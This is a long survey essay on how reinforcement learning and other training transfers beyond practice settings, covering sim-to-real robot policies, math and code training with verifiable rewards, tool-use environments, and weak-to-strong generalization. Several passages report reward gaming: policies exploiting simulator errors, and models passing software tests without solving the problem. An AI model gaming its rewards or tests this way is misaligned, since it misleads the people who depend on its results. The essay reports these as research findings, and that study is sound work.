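Success in the simulator was a poor predictor of success outside it. The copy trained on 50 real demonstrations almost always failed in the simulator but was the best at picking up a real carrot. Simulated RL then made no clear difference to its success with the carrot, but it raised combined successes with bananas and peppers, which were not in the real demonstrations, from 6 to 17 out of 50. This gain is transfer in the strict sense because it is measured against the same model before simulated practice.

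Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different arm and kept real data in use throughout, in a method they call RL-Co. They collected 20 to 50 real demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks and generated 1,000 simulated ones from them. A VLA model first imitated a mixture of the two and then practised by RL in the simulator. During this practice, training minimised

L = L_RL + β · L_real

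where L_RL falls as the policy earns more simulated reward, L_real measures how far its actions depart from those in the real demonstrations, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term keeps the policy from drifting towards behaviour that works only in the simulator.

With real demonstrations alone, π0.5 succeeded in 26.7 per cent of real trials, averaged over the four tasks. Imitating both real and simulated demonstrations raised this to 45.9 per cent, and RL-Co raised it to 66.1 per cent. For an older model, OpenVLA, the same three methods gave 9.1, 40.0 and 64.0 per cent. The clearest gain for π0.5 was in opening a drawer, where the three methods succeeded in 0, 2 and 13 of 20 trials. The improvement at picking and placing objects, from 46 to 52 of 64 trials, could be chance. Shi and colleagues trained only one copy of the model for each condition, so luck in training may explain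 some of the other differences. With unfamiliar objects, the model trained only on real demonstrations did much worse, and the RL-Co model's performance fell the least.

The method also reduced the number of real demonstrations needed. RL-Co did better at opening a drawer with 20 than imitation alone did with 200, which take a person about two working days to collect. Building the simulator for all four tasks took about one day, and the computers then ran unattended for about eleven hours.

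When Shi and colleagues removed the real demonstrations from both stages, success at picking and placing fell from 81.3 to 6.3 per cent. With heavy randomization of the simulated table and background, it was 10.9 per cent. These results show that copying the physical layout of a task and changing its colours is not enough. Simulation alone can do better, however. Shi and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 in which policies transferred directly after large-scale training in sufficiently varied simulations.

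### A simulator learned from video

Developers can train a model to act as a simulator instead of building one by hand. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy in a world model, a network that takes a camera image and the robot's next actions and generates video of what should happen. The policy acted in this video for up to 40 steps, a vision-language model judged whether it had completed the task, and RL used that judgment as the reward. A new practice scene required only an image and an instruction.

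Sharma and colleagues compared RL in the world model with RL in SIMPLER, a simulator built by hand to match the same type of robot. On a real arm, the policy trained in the world model opened a drawer in 58 per cent of trials, against 34 per cent for the one trained in SIMPLER. The world-model policy was also better at putting an eggplant in a sink (72 per cent against 32) and in a basket (78 against 40), but worse at closing the drawer (62 against 74). Only the SIMPLER policy had practised in digital copies of the test scenes, which makes the world-model policy's higher scores more impressive. However, the two policies received different kinds of reward, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the simulators.

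The world model resembles the second narrow system that Ngo proposed as a source of missing examples. It had the realistic samples that Yudkowsky said such a system would need, because researchers had already recorded many real robots handling many objects. Training on those recordings helped the model simulate new scenes, but Sharma and colleagues say it cannot handle a starting image very different from those in its training data. They improved it for the test scenes by adding about 100 real runs per task, and further practice then raised the success rate for closing the drawer to 95 per cent.

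### How small errors add up

No simulator is exact, so it matters how much a small error at each step can change the outcome of a whole task. Suppose that, for the same state and action, the simulator's probability for any set of next states differs from the real probability by at most e. Now imagine a simulated run and a real run that start in the same state. Their outcome distributions overlap by at least 1 − e, so one can pair the random outcomes in such a way that both runs reach the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − e. The policy then sees the same thing in both and acts alike, and the argument repeats. After H steps, the two runs are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − e)ᴴ. The success rates can differ only because of runs that have separated, so

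|success in simulation − real success| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ H · e

With e = 0.001, the simple form H · e limits the difference to 0.1 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the limit reaches 1, which guarantees nothing. The sharper form gives 0.63 over 1,000 steps, so a policy that never failed in the simulator might fail up to 63 per cent of the time on the real robot.

Losses come close to this limit when any departure from the simulation is fatal, as when a part jams and cannot be freed. The limit is a worst case, like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, and actual losses can be far smaller, as the tokamak shows. One second of control took 10,000 steps, so with e = 0.001 almost certain failure would have been within the limit. The controller worked because it kept measuring the plasma and correcting it. A robot arm that moves without feedback and errs by 0.1 millimetres in the same direction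 at each step is 10 centimetres off after 1,000 steps. If it can measure the error and remove half of it before each new step, it is never more than 0.2 millimetres off.

The size of e also depends on which differences matter. A simulated arm almost never ends up in exactly the same place as the real one, so if every position counted as a separate outcome, e would be close to 1. The bound is useful only if we group together positions that are equally good for the task. Shi and colleagues fitted their simulator to an accuracy of 2 centimetres. An error of that size may not matter for pushing a drawer shut, but they also tested inserting a peg 2 centimetres wide into a hole 2.25 centimetres wide, which leaves just over a millimetre on each side. RL-Co succeeded in 42.5 per cent of trials, against 32.5 per cent for imitation of real and simulated demonstrations.

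### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The derivation assumes that e covers every state the policy might reach and every action it might take. Engineers usually measure a simulator's accuracy on a sample of ordinary movements, but training favours whichever movements earn the most reward, including unusual ones. If the simulator makes a gripper's edge slightly too sticky, a policy that lifts objects with the edge will earn more reward than it should, so training will reinforce it. An error that affected one movement in a thousand at the start of training may affect every attempt by the end.

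Searching for the policy with the highest simulated score produces an overestimate of its real success rate, even when the simulator's errors are random. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies each succeed in half of real attempts, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the best-looking policy will seem to succeed about 66 per cent of the time instead of 50. With ten candidates, it would seem to succeed only about 58 per cent of the time. Testing more candidates in the same simulator therefore makes the highest score less trustworthy. When the candidates really differ in quality, choosing the highest score can still be much better than choosing at random.

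Sharma and colleagues warn of policies "exploiting hallucinated physics" in world models, but they did not measure how often this happens. RL-Co provides more direct evidence. When Shi and colleagues removed the real demonstrations from the RL stage but kept them in the earlier stage, real-world success fell substantially. They attribute the drop to drift during simulated practice.

Even so, practice in flawed simulators did more good than harm in these experiments. RL in SIMPLER raised real success at putting an eggplant in a sink from 4 to 32 per cent, and it improved real success on every task except opening the drawer. Shi and colleagues also found that real success generally rose with simulated success during training. Developers seem able to limit exploitation of simulator flaws, at least for tabletop tasks. Randomizing the simulator helps, because a trick then has to work in every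 version of it. Refitting the simulator to the situations the new policy reaches also helps, but this takes more real attempts.

### What the successes share

Engineers could simulate the hand, the drone and the tokamak with old, well-tested equations for rigid bodies, aircraft and magnetic fields, which left a limited number of quantities to randomize or measure. Simulation has worked less well for soft materials and complicated contact. Shi and colleagues' simulator handled only rigid bodies, and Fei and colleagues used real demonstrations and practice to teach their arm to fold cloth.

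The tasks were also short, such as a three-lap race or a pulse of plasma, and the policies received new measurements many times a second. Errors therefore had little time to grow before the policy could respond. The cube was the closest to a long task, and the hand's success rate fell steeply as the number of rotations increased.

Every system also used real data, even when its policy trained only in simulation. Engineers needed the finished hand to discover that the simulator had its finger joints wrong, and they had to fly the drone to learn how its sensors failed. In each case they had a working machine and a safe way to run it before the policy was good. Failures remained common afterwards. Swift lost four of its 25 races by hitting a gate, and the hand failed four times out of five on the hardest scrambles, which was acceptable because it could easily try again.

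## Language models trained on mathematics and code

A language model can practise mathematics using only a computer, and its wrong answers break no equipment, whereas a robot needs people to build and repair it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model about 61,000 attempts at competition problems in 2.6 hours, on one machine with eight GPUs. Training on code is almost as cheap, since a computer can run a program and compare its output with the right one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that most research on RL for reasoning uses only these two subjects.

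Developers hope that a model trained on mathematics and code learns general reasoning habits, such as splitting a problem into steps and noticing its own mistakes. It could then use these habits in fields where checking a single answer takes a year of laboratory work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) connect the interest in mathematics with the long-term aim of automating scientific discovery, and test how far gains in mathematics extend to other tasks.

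### From a checked answer to a better model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned during pretraining to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model then writes solutions to problems whose answers are already known. A program compares the final answer in each solution with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, without anyone reading the reasoning.

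Suppose a model must find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13. The stored answer is 9. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.

| Number of solutions | Method | Final answer | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Note that 7¹² leaves remainder 1, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴ = 2,401 | 9 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Divides 100 by 13 | 9 | 1 | +1.29 |
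| 5 | Various slips | Not 9 | 0 | −0.77 |

The scores come from GRPO, a common method that compares each solution with the others for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward (here 3/8) from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (about 0.48). With k correct solutions out of G, a correct one scores √((G − k)/k) and a wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). Training then makes every token of the three rewarded solutions more likely and every token of the other five less likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

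One of the rewarded solutions mistakenly divides the exponent instead of the power and gets the correct remainder, 9, by coincidence. The checker accepts it, so training reinforces the mistake along with the sound method. The same mistake would fail on most other problems, so training on thousands of them usually favors sound methods. Conversely, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve a problem but lose the reward because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable", and rates exact-answer mathematics among the safer automatic rewards and web search among the riskier ones.

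If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem half the time will produce both right and wrong solutions in 99 per cent of groups of eight, but a model that solves it one time in a thousand will do so in only 0.8 per cent. Cheng and colleagues therefore discarded problems that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts, and problems that a stronger model never solved. Training with this kind of reward can strengthen a skill that a model shows occasionally, but the model cannot learn from problems it always fails.

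### Mathematical practice and other subjects

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models with high mathematics scores and found that most models' gains had not transferred to other subjects. Models trained by RL did better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating written solutions. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a larger model's detailed solutions, and another was trained by RL, with its answers checked only against the correct final answers. The table gives their scores in per cent.

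| Test | Base model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

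The RL copy improved on every test, although its RL training covered only mathematics. The imitating copy became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the base model's token probabilities much more than RL did. One explanation is that an imitator must copy everything in another model's text, including habits unrelated to the reasoning, whereas RL selects among solutions the model wrote itself. The robot arm that imitated flawless simulated demonstrations had a similar weakness, and RL in simulation partly corrected it.

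Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report about 80 per cent for the RL copy on non-mathematical reasoning. Most of that comes from the planning test, where the base model's low starting score of 10.7 per cent makes the relative gain large. Without that test, the same formula gives about 15 per cent.

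A base model may also start with a very low score because it doesn't present answers in the required form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that scored 13 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, largely for this reason. Imitating examples of a different task, finding counterexamples to false theorems, taught it the format and raised its score to 55 per cent. RL on that task then raised the score to 65 per cent. The ten points gained from RL are better evidence of transferred skill than the 42 gained from imitation, which may partly reflect learning the format.

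### Subjects that need their own practice

For each of six subjects, Cheng and colleagues trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. They then tested every copy on all six subjects. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another subject. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output without running it improved meaningfully only when the model was trained on that subject.

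They attribute the difference to pretraining. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science but few logic puzzles, so practice in almost any subject may help bring out their knowledge of the first three. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it directly because it did not vary the pretraining text. If it is right, practice in other subjects may help bring out a model's knowledge of a molecular factory's parts but not of the whole factory, because pretraining text covers only the parts.

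The choice of training subject also matters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a minimum accuracy that a trained model should reach with high probability, which is lower than its ordinary test score. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other subject examined, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on other subjects helped little with writing database queries, where the minimum stayed below 13 per cent whichever other subject was used.

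*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found similarly uneven transfer and proposes a method for choosing which subjects to train on. The method calculates how training on each subject's problems would change the network, then favours subjects whose changes point in a similar direction to those of the other subjects. This requires problems with checkable answers in every subject of interest, so the method can help a developer divide training between algebra and programming, but it can't identify the best preparation for a task that has no such problems.

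### Practice without a right answer

Mathematics problems differ from everyday requests in subject and in how a computer can score the answers. Yin and colleagues varied these two factors separately, training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems and earned rewards for correct answers. Another replied to open-ended chat requests, and a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored its replies. The conversation test measured how often another language model preferred each copy's replies to a reference model's.

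| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat practice improved mathematics and programming about as much as mathematical practice did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Mathematical practice transferred much less to conversation, where the copy trained on mathematics scored less than half as high as the copy trained on chat. More practice with checked answers did not help either, as a model that other researchers had trained this way on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3. The gap between the two copies remained when Yin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model or a different judge.

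Training on a thousand chat requests produced more than half of the full gain in the mathematics score, raising it to 76.4. These requests are very unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably improved its use of mathematics it had already learned. Better formatting explains little of the improvement, because the share of answers with reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent.

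These results suggest that training a model on exam questions may not prepare it well for engineering design. Practice with checked answers helped least with qualities that a single final answer does not capture, and a design has many such qualities. In conversation, a reward model could score these qualities, because people readily say which of two replies they prefer, but no one has compared enough molecular factories to train a reward model on them.

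### Invented offices and websites

Developers also build practice worlds in which a model uses software tools, for example to book a flight or change a customer's record. A program then checks whether the final records are correct. In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 400 such tasks. During training, the model received a hint about the kind of error after a failed step, and attempts with clear, correctable errors had more influence on the next update. The models received no hints at test time. On one task, an untrained model guessed two airport codes, received an error and told the user that no flight existed. The trained model made the same guess, then looked up the right codes and found the fare.

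This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on new tasks of the same type from 14.0 to 40.25 per cent, while ordinary RL raised it to 30.75. On tasks with unfamiliar tools, the gains from this training were less than a fifth as large in percentage points. The success rate rose from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent on a test of web search and memory, and from 16.1 to 20.8 per cent on a set of customer-service tasks. Ordinary RL added about one point on each. Hu and colleagues trained each model once, so luck could account for some of these differences.

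Training environments written by a language model often contain impossible tasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 artificial websites and found that only 48.6 per cent of the tasks on them could be completed. Faults such as missing buttons and broken links made the rest impossible. Automatic inspection and repair raised the share that could be completed to 94.8 per cent. The team then trained a network with fewer than 10 million parameters, far smaller than any language model discussed here, and tested it on websites that other researchers had built.

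Zhang and colleagues' full method raised success from 38.9 to 55.4 per cent on simple browser tasks, from 29.6 to 43.8 in an online shop, and from 12.4 to 18.6 on a more realistic set, compared with training on the unrepaired sites. They observe that the gains were largest where the test most resembled the practice sites. Relative to the scores after training on the unrepaired sites, however, all three gains were between 42 and 50 per cent, so the pattern depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues found their largest gain outside the training domains in retail service. Similar structure may well help transfer, but these two experiments are weak evidence for it.

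In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built practice versions of office work, such as paying only the invoices that a manager has approved. They tested models on 600 workflows in applications not used in training. Training Qwen3.6-27B to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts raised its score from 16.0 to 32.0 per cent. Imitation can evidently transfer well when the practice is close to the test, although Huan and colleagues saw it do damage.

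Jiang and colleagues then trained the stronger model by RL in the same environments. Its test score rose from 37.6 per cent to between 38.3 and 41.3 per cent by the fortieth training step and stayed in that range, while its reward in the practice environments kept rising. A developer who watched only the practice reward would not have noticed that the test score had levelled off. They conclude that the model went on adapting to the practice environments after it had learned everything that would transfer. The small early gain in test score is itself uncertain, because it was not statistically significant.

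The practice offices had other defects. In one round, 28 per cent of them produced no successes in eight attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that 52 per cent of these had a checker that required something not stated in the task, and 23 per cent had missing or inconsistent records. Only a quarter were too hard. The tasks also taught models to act when they shouldn't, because every task required changing a record. After imitation training, two models became five to eight points worse at recognising requests that called for no action. This restraint would matter a great deal on a dangerous task, and a practice environment will not teach it unless models are sometimes rewarded for taking no action.

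These controlled experiments all used small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading commercial systems are more capable and have practised a wider range of tasks, so they may transfer more of what they learn. The experiments still show that a model can improve on the tasks it practised without improving as much on others.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use the ones from pretraining more reliably. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that the base model could already produce the reasoning that RL-trained models use, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as RL training continues.

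Their argument relies on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. Its average pass@1 is 2 per cent and its average pass@100 is 87 per cent. If RL then raises the chance on one problem to 80 per cent and reduces the other to zero, average pass@1 rises to 40 per cent but pass@100 falls to 50 per cent. The trained model is twenty times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the base model would solve more problems on average if it had a hundred attempts at each and someone picked out the correct answers.

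Later experiments found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues report that the effect varies with the task, the size of the model and the settings used to generate answers. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, their RL-trained models solved problems that the base models did not solve. Yin and colleagues found that RL improved pass@k at every k up to 32 on 90 competition problems, though the base model could still catch up with more attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend ability beyond the base model's if training presents problems in a suitable order.

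Part of the disagreement is about what "already able" means. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. If a proof takes 100 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The model is technically able to produce the proof, but no one could obtain it by sampling. If training raises the chance per step to 99 per cent, the model will succeed 37 per cent of the time. RL that only makes existing steps more reliable could therefore still produce work that the base model would, in practice, never finish.

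Nobody can practise designing a molecular factory, so a model would have to get the skill some other way. If Yue and colleagues are right, practice on mathematics and code can only bring out what the pretraining text contained, and no text contains a tested design for such a factory. They found that a model can acquire new patterns by imitating a stronger teacher, but no teacher can do this task. AlphaZero shows that RL can build great skill without any pretraining, but it could learn from its early games of Go because even random play produced a winner. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem has no such signal to learn from.

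### The mathematics forecast

Ngo's 2022 prediction that AI would succeed at mathematics has come true, whether or not the AI's methods are shallow. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in the meantime Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. However, corrections cannot explain most of such a large rise, and Epoch now considers Tier 4 too easy to measure further progress.

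Unlike benchmark problems, research questions have no known answers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, but that is usually far less work than checking a long proof. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). The number of correct and interesting results may be considerably smaller than 722.

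The manuscripts appeared less than five years after Ngo's conversation with Yudkowsky was published, within the period Yudkowsky had mentioned for sound scientific papers. However, they come from mathematics, the field where results are easiest to check, and chemists can't use Lean to check whether a proposed reaction works.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests check only the inputs that somebody thought to include, whereas a formal proof covers every case in its statement. Cheng and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed all its tests. If a program gives a wrong result on 1 per cent of inputs, twenty tests with randomly chosen inputs would all miss the fault with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. RL makes this worse if the model finds ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this failure as the main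 remaining weakness of verifiable rewards.

Tests can also reject good work. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. At least 59.4 per cent of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model trained on such tests would learn to guess unstated requirements, much as the models did in Jiang and colleagues' faulty offices.

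The maintainers of a shared program, who decide which changes to accept, check not only that new code works but also whether other people can read it, whether it repeats existing code, and whether it will cause problems when the program next changes. Ordinary tests measure only whether the code works, so if the tests are sound, the pass rate is an upper limit on the share of changes that a careful maintainer would accept without revision.

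Figures on finished software suggest a similar gap between producing code and producing something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Poor code is only one possible reason, since reviewing changes and deciding what to build also take time. Those steps have no automatic check, and a model cannot practise them tens of thousands of times in an afternoon.

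## Training on easy problems or with weak teachers

Many useful tasks have no automatic check, and people judge work less reliably as it gets harder. A programmer can mark a beginner's exercise with confidence but may be unable to tell whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. Easy-to-hard generalization would let developers train a model only on problems people can mark correctly. Weak-to-strong generalization would let them train it on hard problems even though some of the marks are wrong. Both concern harder problems within the same subject.

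### A small model as teacher

In 2023 nobody had a model far more capable than its human teachers, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI put a small model in the teacher's place. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, using the true labels. This model is the teacher. It then labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
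3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with a perfect teacher.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60 per cent of the test questions correctly, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20, or 60 per cent. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of zero.

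The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as science, ethics and common sense, students typically recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, even with very weak teachers. The largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the PGR was above 40 per cent for some student-teacher pairs of similar size but close to zero with the smallest teachers.

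Results were worst on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person prefers, which was also the task closest to the method's intended use. The student usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Whether a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends on whether they follow a simple pattern. Suppose a teacher gets 60 per cent of its labels right and errs at random. Among 1,000 similar questions whose answer is yes, about 600 will be labelled yes, and a student that looks for a simple pattern will answer yes to all of them. But if the teacher is wrong about every long question, the student can easily learn to make the same mistakes.

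Burns and colleagues found that students became much more accurate than their training labels when the errors in those labels were random, but improved very little when they could reproduce every answer the teacher gave. Real small models used as teachers fall somewhere between these extremes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, it often improved early in training and then got worse as it picked up the teacher's errors, all within the first pass through the data.

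To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues gave the student credit for trusting its own firm answers. In effect, they replaced each label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · teacher's label + α · student's own answer

With α = 0.75, a teacher label of yes (1) and a student prediction that leans clearly towards no (0) give a target of 0.25, so training pushes the student further towards no. For the largest student and the smallest teacher, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It suits questions with a few possible answers, so it does not suit most design work. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried a range of methods, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

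A geometric argument shows what such gains take for granted. Treat the teacher's labels, the student's answers and the truth as three points, and measure error by squared distance. Suppose that the student can learn any rule in some set, that the set includes every blend of two of its members, and that the true rule is in it. If training takes the student to the rule in the set that lies closest to the teacher's labels, then

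student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 25 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 9, the student's error is at most 16. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to a loss that compares probability distributions. It also finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. But the geometric argument only holds if the student can represent the true rule from the start. A weak teacher can help the student find such a rule, but the argument gives no reason to think it could teach a rule the student can't already represent.

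### What the student already knew

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, future models trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's. Second, the students' pretraining data probably already covered much of the material. Simple science questions like those in the tests very likely appear in GPT-4's pretraining text in some form, and its chess data came from games between fairly strong players.

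One experiment avoids part of this objection. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train a newer vision model, which had been pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent, and the same student trained on true labels 74.9 per cent, which gives a PGR of about 42 per cent. The student can't have remembered the answers from pretraining, but it had already learned to tell many kinds of object apart, so it mostly needed the labels to learn their names.

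PGR also doesn't compare the student with the same model before fine-tuning. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than that model, but they could still have a positive PGR by beating their teachers.

For a task like the molecular factory, nobody could calculate the PGR, because the ceiling model has to be trained on true labels and there are none. Even a perfect PGR might not be enough, since a student that recovers the whole gap only matches the ceiling model, whose designs might work just one time in ten.

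### Easy problems with correct answers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared language models that had learned from easy examples with models that had learned from hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. They used six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps, and a seventh based on how well other models predicted the answers.

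Their measure has the same form as PGR but starts from the untrained model, which repairs the problem with the chess results:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Each term is a score on hard questions. With Meta's Llama-2 70B, easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100 per cent of the gap, even though the model saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained on 160. When hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending the same money on easy ones gave better results more often than not.

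Recovering a high percentage of the gap can mean only a small gain in score. If the untrained model scores 50, the model trained on easy problems scores 53 and the model trained on hard problems scores 54, then training on easy problems has recovered 75 per cent of the gap by adding three points.

Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge from pretraining, and they do not claim to have taught the model entirely new skills. Ten school questions are very unlikely to teach a model college physics. The researchers also could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. The effect weakened as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, the share recovered fell from 74 per cent with eighth-grade examples to 57 per cent with third-grade ones.

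### Judging hard answers instead of writing them

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried to get further by training a model to judge solutions, which they expected to be easier than solving problems. They used a collection of competition problems already labelled by difficulty from 1 to 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as the easy problems, with solutions, and levels 4 and 5 as the hard ones, with only the questions.

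Models trained to imitate solutions scored only slightly lower when they were trained only on easy problems. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2 per cent after imitating solutions to easy problems and 35.4 per cent after imitating solutions to problems at all levels. The test covered all five difficulty levels, so the loss on the hard problems alone may be larger.

The evaluator learns from easy problems to judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. It can then help choose among many attempts at a hard problem. Suppose six of ten solutions give the answer 14 and four give 21. A majority vote picks 14. If the evaluator scores the six solutions at 0.1 each and the four at 0.7 each, the totals are 0.6 and 2.8, so a vote weighted by these scores picks 21.

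A 34-billion-parameter model that used such an evaluator scored 52.5 per cent with 1,024 attempts per problem. A model trained on solutions to easy problems had scored at most 46.0 per cent with majority voting over 256 attempts, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts. Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in RL. They report that this can beat both imitation and RL with checked answers when those methods train on problems of every level, even though people had supplied solutions only to the easy ones.

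This result is more encouraging for difficult engineering, where reviewers can often find faults in a design they couldn't have produced. But it depends on the steps of a hard solution resembling those of easy ones. An evaluator that has only graded familiar steps may well reject the unfamiliar idea that a hard problem needs, or accept a bad one. RL would then reward the bad idea, much as it rewarded robot policies that exploited a simulator's mistakes.

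### A finer measure of difficulty

The hopeful results relied mostly on human ideas of difficulty, and on two or three broad levels. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let models decide what was hard. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

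P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one that falls short by 2 has a 12 per cent chance. The fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others.

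The models improved less on questions whose difficulty was further from that of their training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on the next-easiest tenths but much worse on the harder half. When the difficulty gap was large, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than before training. The same pattern appeared in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

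Human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to how hard the problems were for the models. The strongest correlation with difficulty for the models was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems. In that set, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08. A set of problems that people call hard may therefore contain many that are easy for models, which would make transfer from easy to hard problems look better than it is.

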